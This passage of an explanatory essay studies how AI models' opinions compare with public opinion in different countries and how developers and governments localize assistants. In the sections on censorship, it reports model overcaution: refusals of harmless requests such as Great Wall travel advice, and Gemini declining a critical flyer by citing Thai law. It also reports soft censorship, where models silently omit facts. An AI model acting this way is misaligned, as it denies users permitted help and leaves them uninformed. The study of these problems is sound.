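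The same poll question may not mean the same thing in every country. Pew's American questionnaire used "morally wrong" where others used "morally unacceptable". Its question about religion and law named the Bible, the Quran, Hindu teachings or Buddhist dharma, depending on the country, partly because the idea of a religious text fits Western religions better. A Thai who wants dharma to shape the law and a Malaysian who wants the Quran to shape it may have quite different kinds of law in mind.

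National totals also hide disagreements within a country. In Israel, 47% of adults call homosexuality unacceptable, including 40% of Jews and 75% of Muslims. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women call it unacceptable. In Nigeria, 59% of Muslims and 17% of Christians want the Quran to have a great deal of influence on the law. A minority that makes up 8% of a country can't bring a view above a 10% threshold by itself, even if every member holds it. A designer who relies on polls should therefore look at the larger religious, ethnic and regional groups as well as the national total.

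### Scoring a model against a country

To compare a model with a country, researchers usually give the model the survey. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did this with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. They took 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. The method has three steps:

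1. For each question, record the probability that the model gives to each answer.
2. For each country, work out the share of respondents who chose each answer.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of figures, subtract it from 1, and average the results over all the questions.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Sorensen and colleagues also used in their later work. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, it starts from their average, *M*:

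*JS(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )*

*KL(P‖M)*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of *P(i) × log₂(P(i) / M(i))*. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the distributions have no answers in common.

For countries A and B above, the distance is about 0.60, giving a similarity of 0.40. Two countries can easily have low similarity even when their ranges of opinion overlap completely. Suppose 80% of one country want a ban and 10% support each alternative, while in another country 80% want no limits and 10% support each alternative. The two ranges are identical at a 10% threshold, but the similarity is only 0.33. The score reflects how many people hold each view, so it is a poor guide to which views an answer should include.

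Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model of the time. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also far more concentrated on one option than the answers of any country's public. On a question about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

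Naming a country moved the model's answers toward those of people there, sometimes by way of a stereotype. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is unacceptable, which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose. When asked how a Russian would reply, the model gave that answer 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians had chosen the latter. Translating the questions did not reliably move the answers toward those of the language's speakers.

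The Jensen-Shannon measure used by Durmus and colleagues ignores the order of the answers, so "agree strongly" is as far from "agree" as from "disagree strongly". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a distance that counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. If everyone in a country chose "agree strongly" and a model always chose "agree", the next of four options, this method would give a similarity of 0.67, while the Jensen-Shannon measure would give 0. The Jensen-Shannon measure also counts every respondent equally, whereas *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of models with Asian public opinion, applies the surveys' demographic weights first. The dataset covers 138 countries but, as *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) notes, pollsters did not ask every question in every country, so two countries'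 scores may rest on different questions.

### Where models fall on the same surveys

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on ten questions from the World Values Survey and measured how far each version's answers were from those of 112 countries. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to Pourdavood's summary. Telling a model to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases, but large gaps remained, especially for poorer countries.

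In July 2026, The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 of the most capable models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post, quotes much of the article. The test placed each model on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). Most models were secular and self-expressive, like the rich Western democracies, and generally more so than those countries. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was also self-expressive but more traditional than nearly every country.

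A model's country of origin said little about its place on the map. *AI Worldviews*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz, places GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in almost the same spot, but puts DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, at opposite ends of the traditional-secular scale. Origin mattered more on a dispute between states. Popular American and Chinese models gave similar answers on same-sex marriage but differed widely on whether Taiwan is an independent country, and the Chinese model strongly disagreed that it is. Because the map has only two scales, models close together on it may still disagree about particular questions.

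Pourdavood's test, from March 2026, covers one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in more depth. He asked it his 55 questions five times each and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. Because he picked questions that divide countries, the results probably exaggerate how unusual Claude's views are in general.

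On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer fell outside the range of national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. It rated the death penalty 1, while the lowest national average was 1.67. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that "no human population holds". That is true of averages, but it makes Claude sound stranger than it is. A country can average 10 only if everyone answers 10, so any individual who answers 10 also falls outside the range of all 90 countries' averages, as plenty of Swedes and Germans would. A fairer test would be to count how many people in each country share Claude's whole set of answers.

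He then rewrote each question as a request for advice. The question about homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son had just come out, and whose own parents wanted him to condemn the son's homosexuality. For 12 countries, Pourdavood added a sentence telling Claude where the user was writing from. A second copy of Claude rated each reply's implied position, and a human who checked 40 replies mostly agreed with the ratings. Naming the country made almost no difference. Claude's position stayed the same in three-quarters of the comparisons with national data. When it did change, it moved toward the country's average 60% of the time.

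This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' findings, because they told the model to play a person from a country, while Pourdavood only mentioned where the user lived. A model may be able to reproduce typical Nigerian opinions when asked and still give a Nigerian user the same advice as anyone else.

Pourdavood suggests that Anthropic's constitution pushes Claude to extremes, because a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response has no natural stopping point. He acknowledges that his evidence can't establish this, since he tested no model without such training. The Economist's results count somewhat against it, because most models from other companies ended up in the same corner. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the test doesn't show the effect of the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026.

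### A model's own position and the range it presents

A survey answer records a single position, so a survey can miss when a model presents a range of reasonable opinions. The Economist asked models whether schools should teach children that a person's gender identity can differ from their biological sex. ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok objected, and Claude declined to take a side and set out the arguments for and against. Claude's reply counts as a refusal on a survey, even though it was the only one of the three that gave the user a range.

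A high similarity score wouldn't show that a model presents a good range of opinion either. A model that called abortion wrong in 47% of its replies to Americans would match their opinion almost perfectly, but each user would hear only one side, which is the drawback of distributional pluralism.

Survey instructions can also draw out opinions that a model would not normally state. Pourdavood instructed Claude to choose the option that best represented its view and not to explain. When he removed these instructions, refusals rose from 15% of replies to 44%. On the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the instructions, its answers were almost identical. Its leaning was stable, but users who simply asked for its opinion would often not see it.

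A leaning may still affect what an answer includes. In the advice test, 61% of Claude's replies gave several perspectives but leaned toward one, 30% gave a clear recommendation, and 5% weighed the views equally. Clear recommendations were more common on gender and family (80%) than on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia (13%). But these users had asked what to do, and a parent whose son has just come out wants help more than a summary of world opinion. A tester can learn what range a model presents only by asking it for the main views on a question and checking which are missing. A model that rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 could still explain the Nigerian majority's reasons in terms that Nigerians would recognize, while a model that declines to rate it could leave those reasons out.

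## Deciding what national law and local norms may change

Surveys can show what people in a country think, but requests for a local version of an assistant often come from the country's government or a company close to it. *Localization* means any change to an assistant's behavior for one country, whether the developer or a government wants it. The *common floor* is the set of rules and factual standards that a developer keeps the same in every country.

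### Three kinds of request

Suppose Japan's justice ministry asked a developer for a Japanese version of the assistant. It might want a different tone, with polite Japanese and the correct legal terms. It might want the assistant to withhold content that the law forbids, such as the names of juvenile offenders, which Japan's Juvenile Act generally bars publications from printing. It might also want a different balance of views, with less space for abolition in answers on the death penalty, since most Japanese people support executions.

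Tone is the easiest change to grant. People follow an answer better when it uses their own legal terms, school subjects and forms of politeness, and they lose no information. But local terms can imply a position. People in Tehran say "Persian Gulf" and people in Abu Dhabi say "Arabian Gulf" for the same water. A ministry could also ask an assistant to speak respectfully of a ruling family, and the model might comply by leaving out criticism. A developer can check for this by translating the local answer back and comparing its claims with those in the global answer.

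A developer may have little choice about removing content that a national law forbids, because the government can block the service or prosecute the company's local staff. Democratic legislatures also passed many of these laws, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, and citizens can read them and challenge them in court. The objection to complying is that it makes the company an enforcer, and usually an overcautious one, because a regulator may fine it for leaving forbidden content in but will hardly ever fine it for removing too much. Models add to the problem because they learn from examples what a forbidden topic covers, and can easily refuse harmless questions on related subjects.

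A government's one good argument for a different balance of views is that the global version already has a balance, and much of it is foreign. Most models in The Economist's test leaned secular and individualist, so giving local beliefs more room could correct a real fault. But while a developer can attach a notice where a paragraph is missing, a user who reads four sentences for one side and one for the other can't tell that a ministry chose the proportions. Such requests also have no natural limit, while a statute's text at least limits what it requires.

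When an assistant balances opinions by another country's standards, developers can fix much of the problem without taking instructions from a government. In an answer about the death penalty in Japan, for example, they could add Japanese polling and the reasons Japanese people give for keeping executions. Those additions would improve the answer for everyone, and users could check them, whereas removing the case for abolition would only leave users less informed.

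### OpenAI's localization statement

OpenAI's statement on its work with governments, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026), notes that few countries can build a leading model themselves. Most want to adapt one, and governments have told OpenAI that they want more than a translation. Through its OpenAI for Countries program, the company is exploring local systems that run on its global model.

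Three limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every deployment, including those made with governments:

- The models must not enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance.
- Nobody may use them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes.
- OpenAI will protect people's privacy when they use AI.

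These mostly restrict what someone does with a model. They would rule out an assistant that helped police compile lists of dissidents or told opposition voters the wrong election date. It is much less clear whether they would rule out one that described the opposition accurately but briefly.

OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires the company to leave something out, the assistant must say in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It must also disclose anything added. In the Japanese example, the assistant might write that it has left out an offender's name because the Juvenile Act restricts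 its publication.

Under this policy, the justice ministry would get the polite Japanese it asked for. If its legal reading were right, it would also get the names removed, with a notice. It is less clear how the policy applies to the third request, because the promise concerns facts, such as whether executions deter murder, and how much space abolition deserves is mostly a question of value. OpenAI ties the promise to its rule on objectivity, which covers views but leaves open whose acceptance of them counts. OpenAI could therefore give abolition less space in Japan than in France and still keep its promise. The statement also promises local systems that reflect "cultural norms and values", which seems to call for more than a change of tone.

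The notices will work only if the developer recognizes when a model has left something out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They separated hard censorship, meaning refusals, error messages and canned denials, from soft censorship, in which a model answers but leaves out or plays down something important. Models typically showed one or the other and rarely both. A developer can easily attach a notice to a refusal, but when training has taught a model to skip an awkward episode in a politician's career, users will see no notice unless someone has built a step that produces it.

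### What the exception for legal compliance leaves open

The February promise rests on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which says localization may never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Objectivity sits above that level, so the model can depart from it to comply with a government's laws, but not merely to satisfy a government's wishes. A separate rule on applicable law narrows the exception. Compliance must be consistent with the red lines, and the model will still give safety-critical information and must avoid undermining "users' ability to form informed opinions".

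OpenAI does not define what counts as a legal requirement. A statute clearly counts, but governments often apply pressure by other means. In February 2024 an Indian minister said in a post that Google's assistant, Gemini, had broken Indian law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. No court had ruled on the answer. A developer that treats a minister's post as law will remove far more than the legislature banned.

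A law could also require a particular balance, for instance by requiring every mention of a territorial dispute to present the national claim as correct. Obeying such a law seems to fall under the exception but also to violate the duty to protect informed opinion. OpenAI could perhaps satisfy both by including the claim and labeling it as legally required text, which would be honest, though awkward to read.

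The promises also cover fewer people than they appear to. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models and organizations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles. A ministry could buy access for its staff and leave out the notices. OpenAI points out that users can still go to its consumer products for a transparent experience, but this works only where the state hasn't blocked those products.

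OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the Model Spec's red-line principles also include a commitment never to use system messages, the instructions it sends to a model before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. That commitment doesn't mention further training, which a developer can also use to build a local slant into the model. The general rule on localization does cover training, with the same exception for law. OpenAI's notes on its August 2026 update to the Model Spec list no change to either rule.

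### Estonia, the Emirates and other companies

The only local version that OpenAI named in February is a pilot for students in Estonia, which adds the national curriculum and local teaching methods to the education edition of ChatGPT. Most of this is uncontroversial, since a student revising for an Estonian exam needs the Estonian syllabus. But a curriculum also determines which historical questions pupils should treat as open, and some of those choices are sensitive in a country with a large Russian-speaking minority. The education edition also appears to be one of the organizational products for which OpenAI recommends, but does not require, its consumer principles.

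A more difficult project became public on the same day. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a version for the United Arab Emirates' government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the Emirates hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That request concerns political balance, but the account comes from one unnamed source and describes a hope rather than an agreed feature. No launch seems to have been reported since.

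OpenAI planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the Emirates, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits content and telling users when that happens. An advantage of offering two versions is that residents could compare the official line with another answer. The design also puts OpenAI in an uncomfortable position, because having investors close to the government would make it harder to refuse the government's requests. The chairman of G42 is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and an investment firm that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in 2025.

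Google's handling of maps gives some idea of how it might handle disputed questions in Gemini. Google Maps has long shown disputed borders differently depending on where the user is. In February 2025, after President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico, it began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. If an assistant followed this practice, people on each side of a dispute would see their own government's claim, and only outsiders would see that the matter was disputed.

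Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, which dates from several generations of models ago, describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis. The exceptions did not lift Anthropic's ban on using Claude for censorship, so an agency is not allowed to use Claude to find posts to delete. This leaves open whether Anthropic itself would remove something from Claude's answers because a national law required it.

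### China's rules and their measured effects

In China, the state decides what output is acceptable and companies enforce its rules. The country's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, reports that companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. The regulator also audits models after launch. In a 2025 campaign, it reported that companies had improved their filters for politically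 sensitive material.

A ban on harming the nation's image is worded as a ban on content, but it has no clear limits, so in practice it works as a demand about balance. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) measured how models behave under these rules. They wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question, generally in 100 separate conversations per model.

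When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even excluding refusals.

Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. Another, asked about internet censorship, wrote that the government manages the internet according to the law, but did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. The figure for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, similar to the GPT models, so the rules did not obviously make every Chinese model less accurate. Some errors will also have been ordinary mistakes by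 models that had little information about a person.

Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation might explain these differences. Chinese training text lacks much of what censors have deleted, which should affect answers in Chinese most. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The two groups behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't account for the whole difference either. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the measures took effect.

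All of this fits the view that companies restrict answers to comply with the rules. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove this, because they compared existing models and could not observe the same model with and without regulation. ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. Most of the models also date from 2023. The practical warning for designers is that refusals can spread widely. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

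### The American order on "unbiased" AI

The United States has set standards for AI output through federal purchasing. An executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and acknowledgment of uncertainty. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet that last condition by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and specifications.

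Any government may decide what it buys, and few taxpayers would want officials to rely on a partisan tool. The order also responds to actual failures. In February 2024, Google's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google apologized. The order's weakness is that it lets the government define neutrality. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of ideological dogma and objects to ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about these ideas along party lines, and whether unconscious bias affects decisions is partly a question for research. A vendor could reasonably fear losing a contract for giving these ideas a fair hearing.

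The order is far milder than China's measures. It applies to federal contracts, requires no approval before a public launch and punishes nobody for criticizing the government. It could still affect ordinary users, because a company may find it simpler to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has since moved closer to regulating the consumer market. In July 2026 it sought comment on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls that premise speculative. American developers that resist other countries' demands about balance now have to explain how their own government's demands differ.

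### Whether everyone should get the same floor

Critics of a single worldwide standard call it cultural imposition, because a few companies, mostly in California, would decide for everyone which moral questions are open. Elected parliaments already regulate broadcasters and approve textbooks, and it is hard to see why they should have less say over a program that children consult every day. In Indonesia, where 93% of adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, many parents would object to an assistant that presents its morality as undecided, much as many Swedish parents would object to one that treats it as a sin.

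Defenders of a common floor reply that readers can still reject an argument after the assistant describes it, and that a government's request may not reflect the views of the people it governs. Where criticism is dangerous, it is hard to find out what those views are. The reply is persuasive if the floor requires only accurate facts, safety information and notices about omissions. It is weaker if the floor requires the same list of acceptable views everywhere, because calling a question open is itself a judgment that many religious people reject.

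A company that adapts to local norms faces the opposite charge, that it helps governments censor. Companies answer that the alternative may be worse. Google made this argument in 2006 when it opened a censored Chinese search engine that notified users whenever it had removed results. In 2010 it stopped censoring and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, and Chinese users were left mainly with domestic search engines that operated under the state's rules. Supporters of engagement can point out that users lost a service that told them when results were missing, while opponents can reply that four years of compliance did not loosen the rules.

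Much depends on whether the restricted version replaces a free one or sits beside it. An official Emirati chatbot takes little from residents who can still use the global ChatGPT. If a state blocks the global version once the local one exists, the developer has helped it close off a source of information. Albergotti thinks governments will find AI harder to control than social media, because people can run small open models on their own phones. Those models help people with the skill to run them, who probably need an uncensored assistant less than most.

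Restrictions may also spread to people whom the law doesn't cover. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. It sent the requests from Australia to computers mostly in the United States. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% about countries with restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy, though the request had no evident connection to Thailand apart from its subject. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping, but then criticized Donald Trump or King Charles.

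The Oversight Board calls the possible result "censorship-by-proxy". It used few prompts and could not determine the cause, which might be training text, safety tuning or deliberate restriction. Caution could explain part of the gap, since having a protest flyer can lead to prison in some countries but not in others. But that reason doesn't apply to a poem that someone in Sydney wants for themselves. The board recommends that companies publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, including training, and tell users which country's restriction affected an answer. OpenAI's notices would cover part of the second recommendation, but they wouldn't address restrictions that a model has picked up without anyone intending it.

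### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights has spent half a century deciding how far countries may differ under a shared set of rights. It hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. A state that restricts speech must show that the restriction is prescribed by law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting health or morals, and is necessary in a democratic society. The court gives governments some latitude, known as the *margin of appreciation*, in judging what is necessary. The margin is wider on moral questions where European countries disagree, and narrower for political debate and intimate parts of a person's identity.

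In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's seizure of a book for schoolchildren that included frank advice on sex, although the book circulated freely in other member states. The court found no uniform European idea of morals and thought national authorities were better placed to judge. But it also held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and that the court makes the final decision on whether a restriction is allowed.

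Two Irish cases are even closer to an assistant's situation. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the court accepted that Ireland could forbid abortions sought for reasons of health and well-being, even though most member states allowed them. Yet in *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), it had ruled that Ireland could not stop counselors from telling women about abortion clinics abroad. A developer could similarly follow local law on conduct while resisting limits on information.

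The precedent has limits. The court's judges hear both sides and apply a treaty that its members chose to sign, while a developer decides in private and has a commercial interest in the outcome. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that the margin suits questions that affect a whole population but fails minorities, because it defers to the majority that burdens them. The doctrine also has less standing outside Europe. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, rejected it for freedom of expression in 2011. A developer that uses the margin for a global product should therefore also adopt the court's tests and keep the margin narrow where the court does.

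### A ban on favorable depictions of homosexuality

Suppose a country's law forbids favorable depictions of homosexuality, and its government asks for a local version of an assistant. Russia has had such a law since 2013 for material that reaches minors, and since 2022 for all ages. The developer should first check what the statute covers. If it protects only minors, the developer has no reason to restrict adults. If it covers "depictions", it probably applies to a love story but not to a summary of other countries' marriage laws. The developer should then sort the government's list of requests on that basis.

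| The government asks for | Kind of request | A defensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The national language and local terms for family members | Tone | Grant, but avoid terms that insult gay people |
| No stories that show gay couples favorably | Removal | Comply inside the country if the law clearly applies, with a notice |
| No arguments for repealing the law | Removal that also changes the balance | Refuse unless a binding law plainly requires it, then add a notice |
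| A statement that homosexuality is an illness | False fact | Refuse |
| No advice on HIV for gay men | Removal of safety information | Refuse |
| The names of users who ask about gay life | Help with persecution | Refuse |

OpenAI's published rules support most of these responses. The red lines on persecution and privacy forbid handing over names so that people can be punished. The promise about facts rules out calling homosexuality an illness, since the World Health Organization removed it from its list of disorders in 1990. The rules are harder to apply to arguments for repeal. Leaving them out would omit one side of a contested question, which the objectivity rule is meant to prevent, but the exception for legal compliance appears to allow it.

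European case law would not support such a ban. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), the court ruled against Russia's law on material for minors and refused to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's acceptance. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), it ruled against Lithuania for restricting a book of fairy tales that included some same-sex couples. A developer that follows these cases might obey the law where it must, but would have no reason to go further to please the government. It could keep the global version and remove only what the law requires, instead of building a special version.

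The wording of the notice matters too. In Albergotti's example, the assistant might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the country's law. That could frighten someone who only asked a question, and it may be wrong, since such laws often punish publishing rather than asking. The assistant would do better to say that national law restricts what it can provide on the subject, name the law, and state that it has left out arguments in favor of same-sex relationships. The restriction should depend on the user's location rather than the language of the question, so that an emigrant writing in the same language from Berlin gets the full answer.

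A user inside the country who asks whether gay relationships should be legal would then read what the law punishes, what most citizens think and why, and that many other countries have legalized them. The user would know from the notice that there is another side to look for. If the government banned the notice as well, the answer would look complete even though it left that side out. OpenAI could not offer such a version to consumers without breaking its own rule, so it would have to withdraw ChatGPT from the country, which would hurt people who use it for schoolwork or medical questions.

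## Writing one answer for readers in different countries

Most contested questions reach an assistant with no government instructions attached and no country named. Somebody types "Should the government provide health insurance?", and the same reply has to be useful in Ohio, Leeds or Lagos. A designer can have the assistant work through five steps:

1. Decide whether the question concerns a particular country.
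2. Look for evidence of the user's country and judge how reliable it is.
3. Separate facts that hold everywhere from local law and from values.
4. Choose a form for the answer.
5. Say whose debate the answer describes.

An assistant that skips the second and fifth steps usually gives an American answer without labelling it as one. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 3,077 real English-language questions. About 9% of the answers relied on American laws, institutions or norms when the question pointed to no country. Letting the models search the web did not help overall (the figure with search was 13%). Many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so the rate is probably higher on questions where the country matters.

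### Which country the question is about

An answer to "Should Japan abolish the death penalty?" should draw on the Japanese debate, whoever is asking. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" isn't about any particular country, so the user's location matters only if the answer reports how popular each view is. Questions that depend on a country but don't name one, such as whether people should be allowed to own guns, are harder because the assistant has to look for clues about which country is meant.

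| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I live in Canada" | The country whose laws apply to the user | The question may be about somewhere else |
| "I'm Canadian" | Citizenship, and perhaps a vote | The user may live abroad |
| The name of a law or institution | Usually one country | Australia and the United States both have a program called Medicare |
| A currency | A group of countries | Canadians, Australians and Ecuadorians all pay in dollars |
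| The location of the internet connection | Where the user is now | Travelers, and people who disguise their location |
| Query language | A long list of possible countries | Migrants, students abroad and most users of English |

Two weak clues that fit together can indicate a user's country better than either one alone. A user who writes "labour" and mentions dollars is probably not American, and may well be Canadian or Australian.

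How much evidence the assistant needs about a reader's country should depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of Canadian accountants having to correct AI tax advice based on US rules, and a guide warning that chatbots bring foreign law into British employment disputes and miss tribunal deadlines. Mentioning the Netherlands before Canada in an answer about euthanasia is unlikely to cause that kind of harm. A sensible rule is that the assistant may use a weak clue to choose which country to discuss first, but needs a strong one to leave the others out.

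Guessing a user's country from clues also risks profiling, a problem Ceron and colleagues leave open. A user who mentions rupees may be surprised to get an answer about Indian politics, and annoyed if she is Pakistani. Stating the assumption ("assuming you are in India") lets her correct it.

### Facts, law and values

People who expect to fall ill are more eager to buy health insurance than people who don't, so a purely voluntary scheme tends to attract customers who are expensive to cover and has to raise its prices. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it can happen in any country. Whether the state must cover a particular person depends on each country's law. How much healthy people should pay toward the care of sick people is a question of values.

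A writer can check whether each sentence would still be true for a reader in another country. The sentence about adverse selection would be, so it belongs in every version of the answer, stated with the same confidence. A sentence about the law stays true only if it names the country. A sentence about values should describe a position that people hold and their reasons for it.

False balance often begins when an answer treats a fact as a value. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi describes testing six assistants on the war in Ukraine. The Western ones were accurate in 86% to 95% of cases and endorsed no propaganda, but when he asked who had provoked the conflict, they often gave evasive replies, such as that it "depends on one's perspective". His criticism of these replies is partly fair. Who provoked the war is a question about causes, and people do disagree about the part NATO's expansion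 played. Whether Russia invaded is not open to dispute in the same way, but a reader who sees the perspectives first may think it is. The answer should first state that Russia invaded Ukraine, and then explain that the disagreement is about the causes.

### Four forms for the answer

Models already vary the form of their answers when nobody specifies one. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short topics with no country attached, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". In English and without further instructions, the four American models used US rules alone in 29% of answers, compared countries in 35% and stayed general in 35%. (In Chinese, they used China's rules far more often.) Telling them to be direct and concise hardly changed the US-only share, but telling them to give only one answer raised it to 70%. A developer who tries to stop an assistant from hedging can therefore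 accidentally make it give more unlabeled American answers.

An answer that covers one country's debate, and says which country, is the best form when the user has named a country or the clues are strong. It is short, and it can discuss the laws and parties the user has to deal with. It fails when the assistant guesses the wrong country, though the label limits the damage because the reader can see the mistake. Wang and Suresh recommend stating the assumed scope at the beginning of the response, which makes sense because a reader who learns in the last line that the answer was about Canada has already absorbed the rest.

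When countries have tried different policies, an answer can compare them side by side, showing how each policy has worked and what people there dislike about it. These comparisons get long quickly and invite stereotypes. With two sentences per country, a writer tends to produce "Americans value freedom and Swedes value solidarity", which leaves out the many Americans and Swedes who disagree. Describing the main disagreement within each country avoids this but takes more space. Writers also need to choose the countries carefully, or every comparison will consist of the United States, Britain and Sweden.

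An answer can sort positions by their underlying values without naming a country. On euthanasia, it could set out the case from personal choice, the case from the sanctity of life, and the worry that old or disabled people will feel pressure to die. This approach requires no guess about the reader's location, and it suits moral questions on which the arguments are much the same everywhere. On policy questions, it can be too abstract to use, because it doesn't tell readers which options their country has already adopted or ruled out. It can also create false balance by giving each value equal space, even when the evidence undercuts a claim that one side relies on. The list of values can itself be parochial, since someone who studied philosophy or economics in English may readily think of liberty, equality and efficiency but leave out duties to parents or to God.

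If someone asks how long they have to challenge a dismissal, the only responsible way to start is to ask which country they work in, because any figure the assistant gives without knowing could be wrong. But the same question is an obstacle if the assistant asks it before giving an opinion about the death penalty. Wang and Suresh note that frequent requests for clarification add to the burden on newcomers and foreign students, who may not know the official terms. Another problem, which they don't discuss, is that a gay user in a country that punishes homosexuality may not want to tell a company where he is before learning what the arguments are.

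For most contested policy questions, combining forms works better than using any one alone. The assistant can group the positions by the values behind them in a short paragraph, add one or two national examples, and end by asking whether the user has a country in mind. The user gets a useful answer immediately and can ignore the question.

An assistant can show which country's debate it is describing by adding a few words. It can write "critics in Germany say" instead of "critics say", and "most Japanese adults supported this in a 2024 survey" instead of "most people support this". If the law of the user's country has forced the assistant to leave something out, it should say so next to the country's name.

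### One answer about health insurance, written three ways

Here is a reply to "Should the government provide health insurance?" that assumes an American reader and never says so:

> Supporters argue that a single-payer system would cover everyone and cut administrative costs. Opponents argue that it would raise taxes and force people to give up private plans they like. Progressives generally favor Medicare for All, moderates prefer a public option, and conservatives want more competition between insurers.

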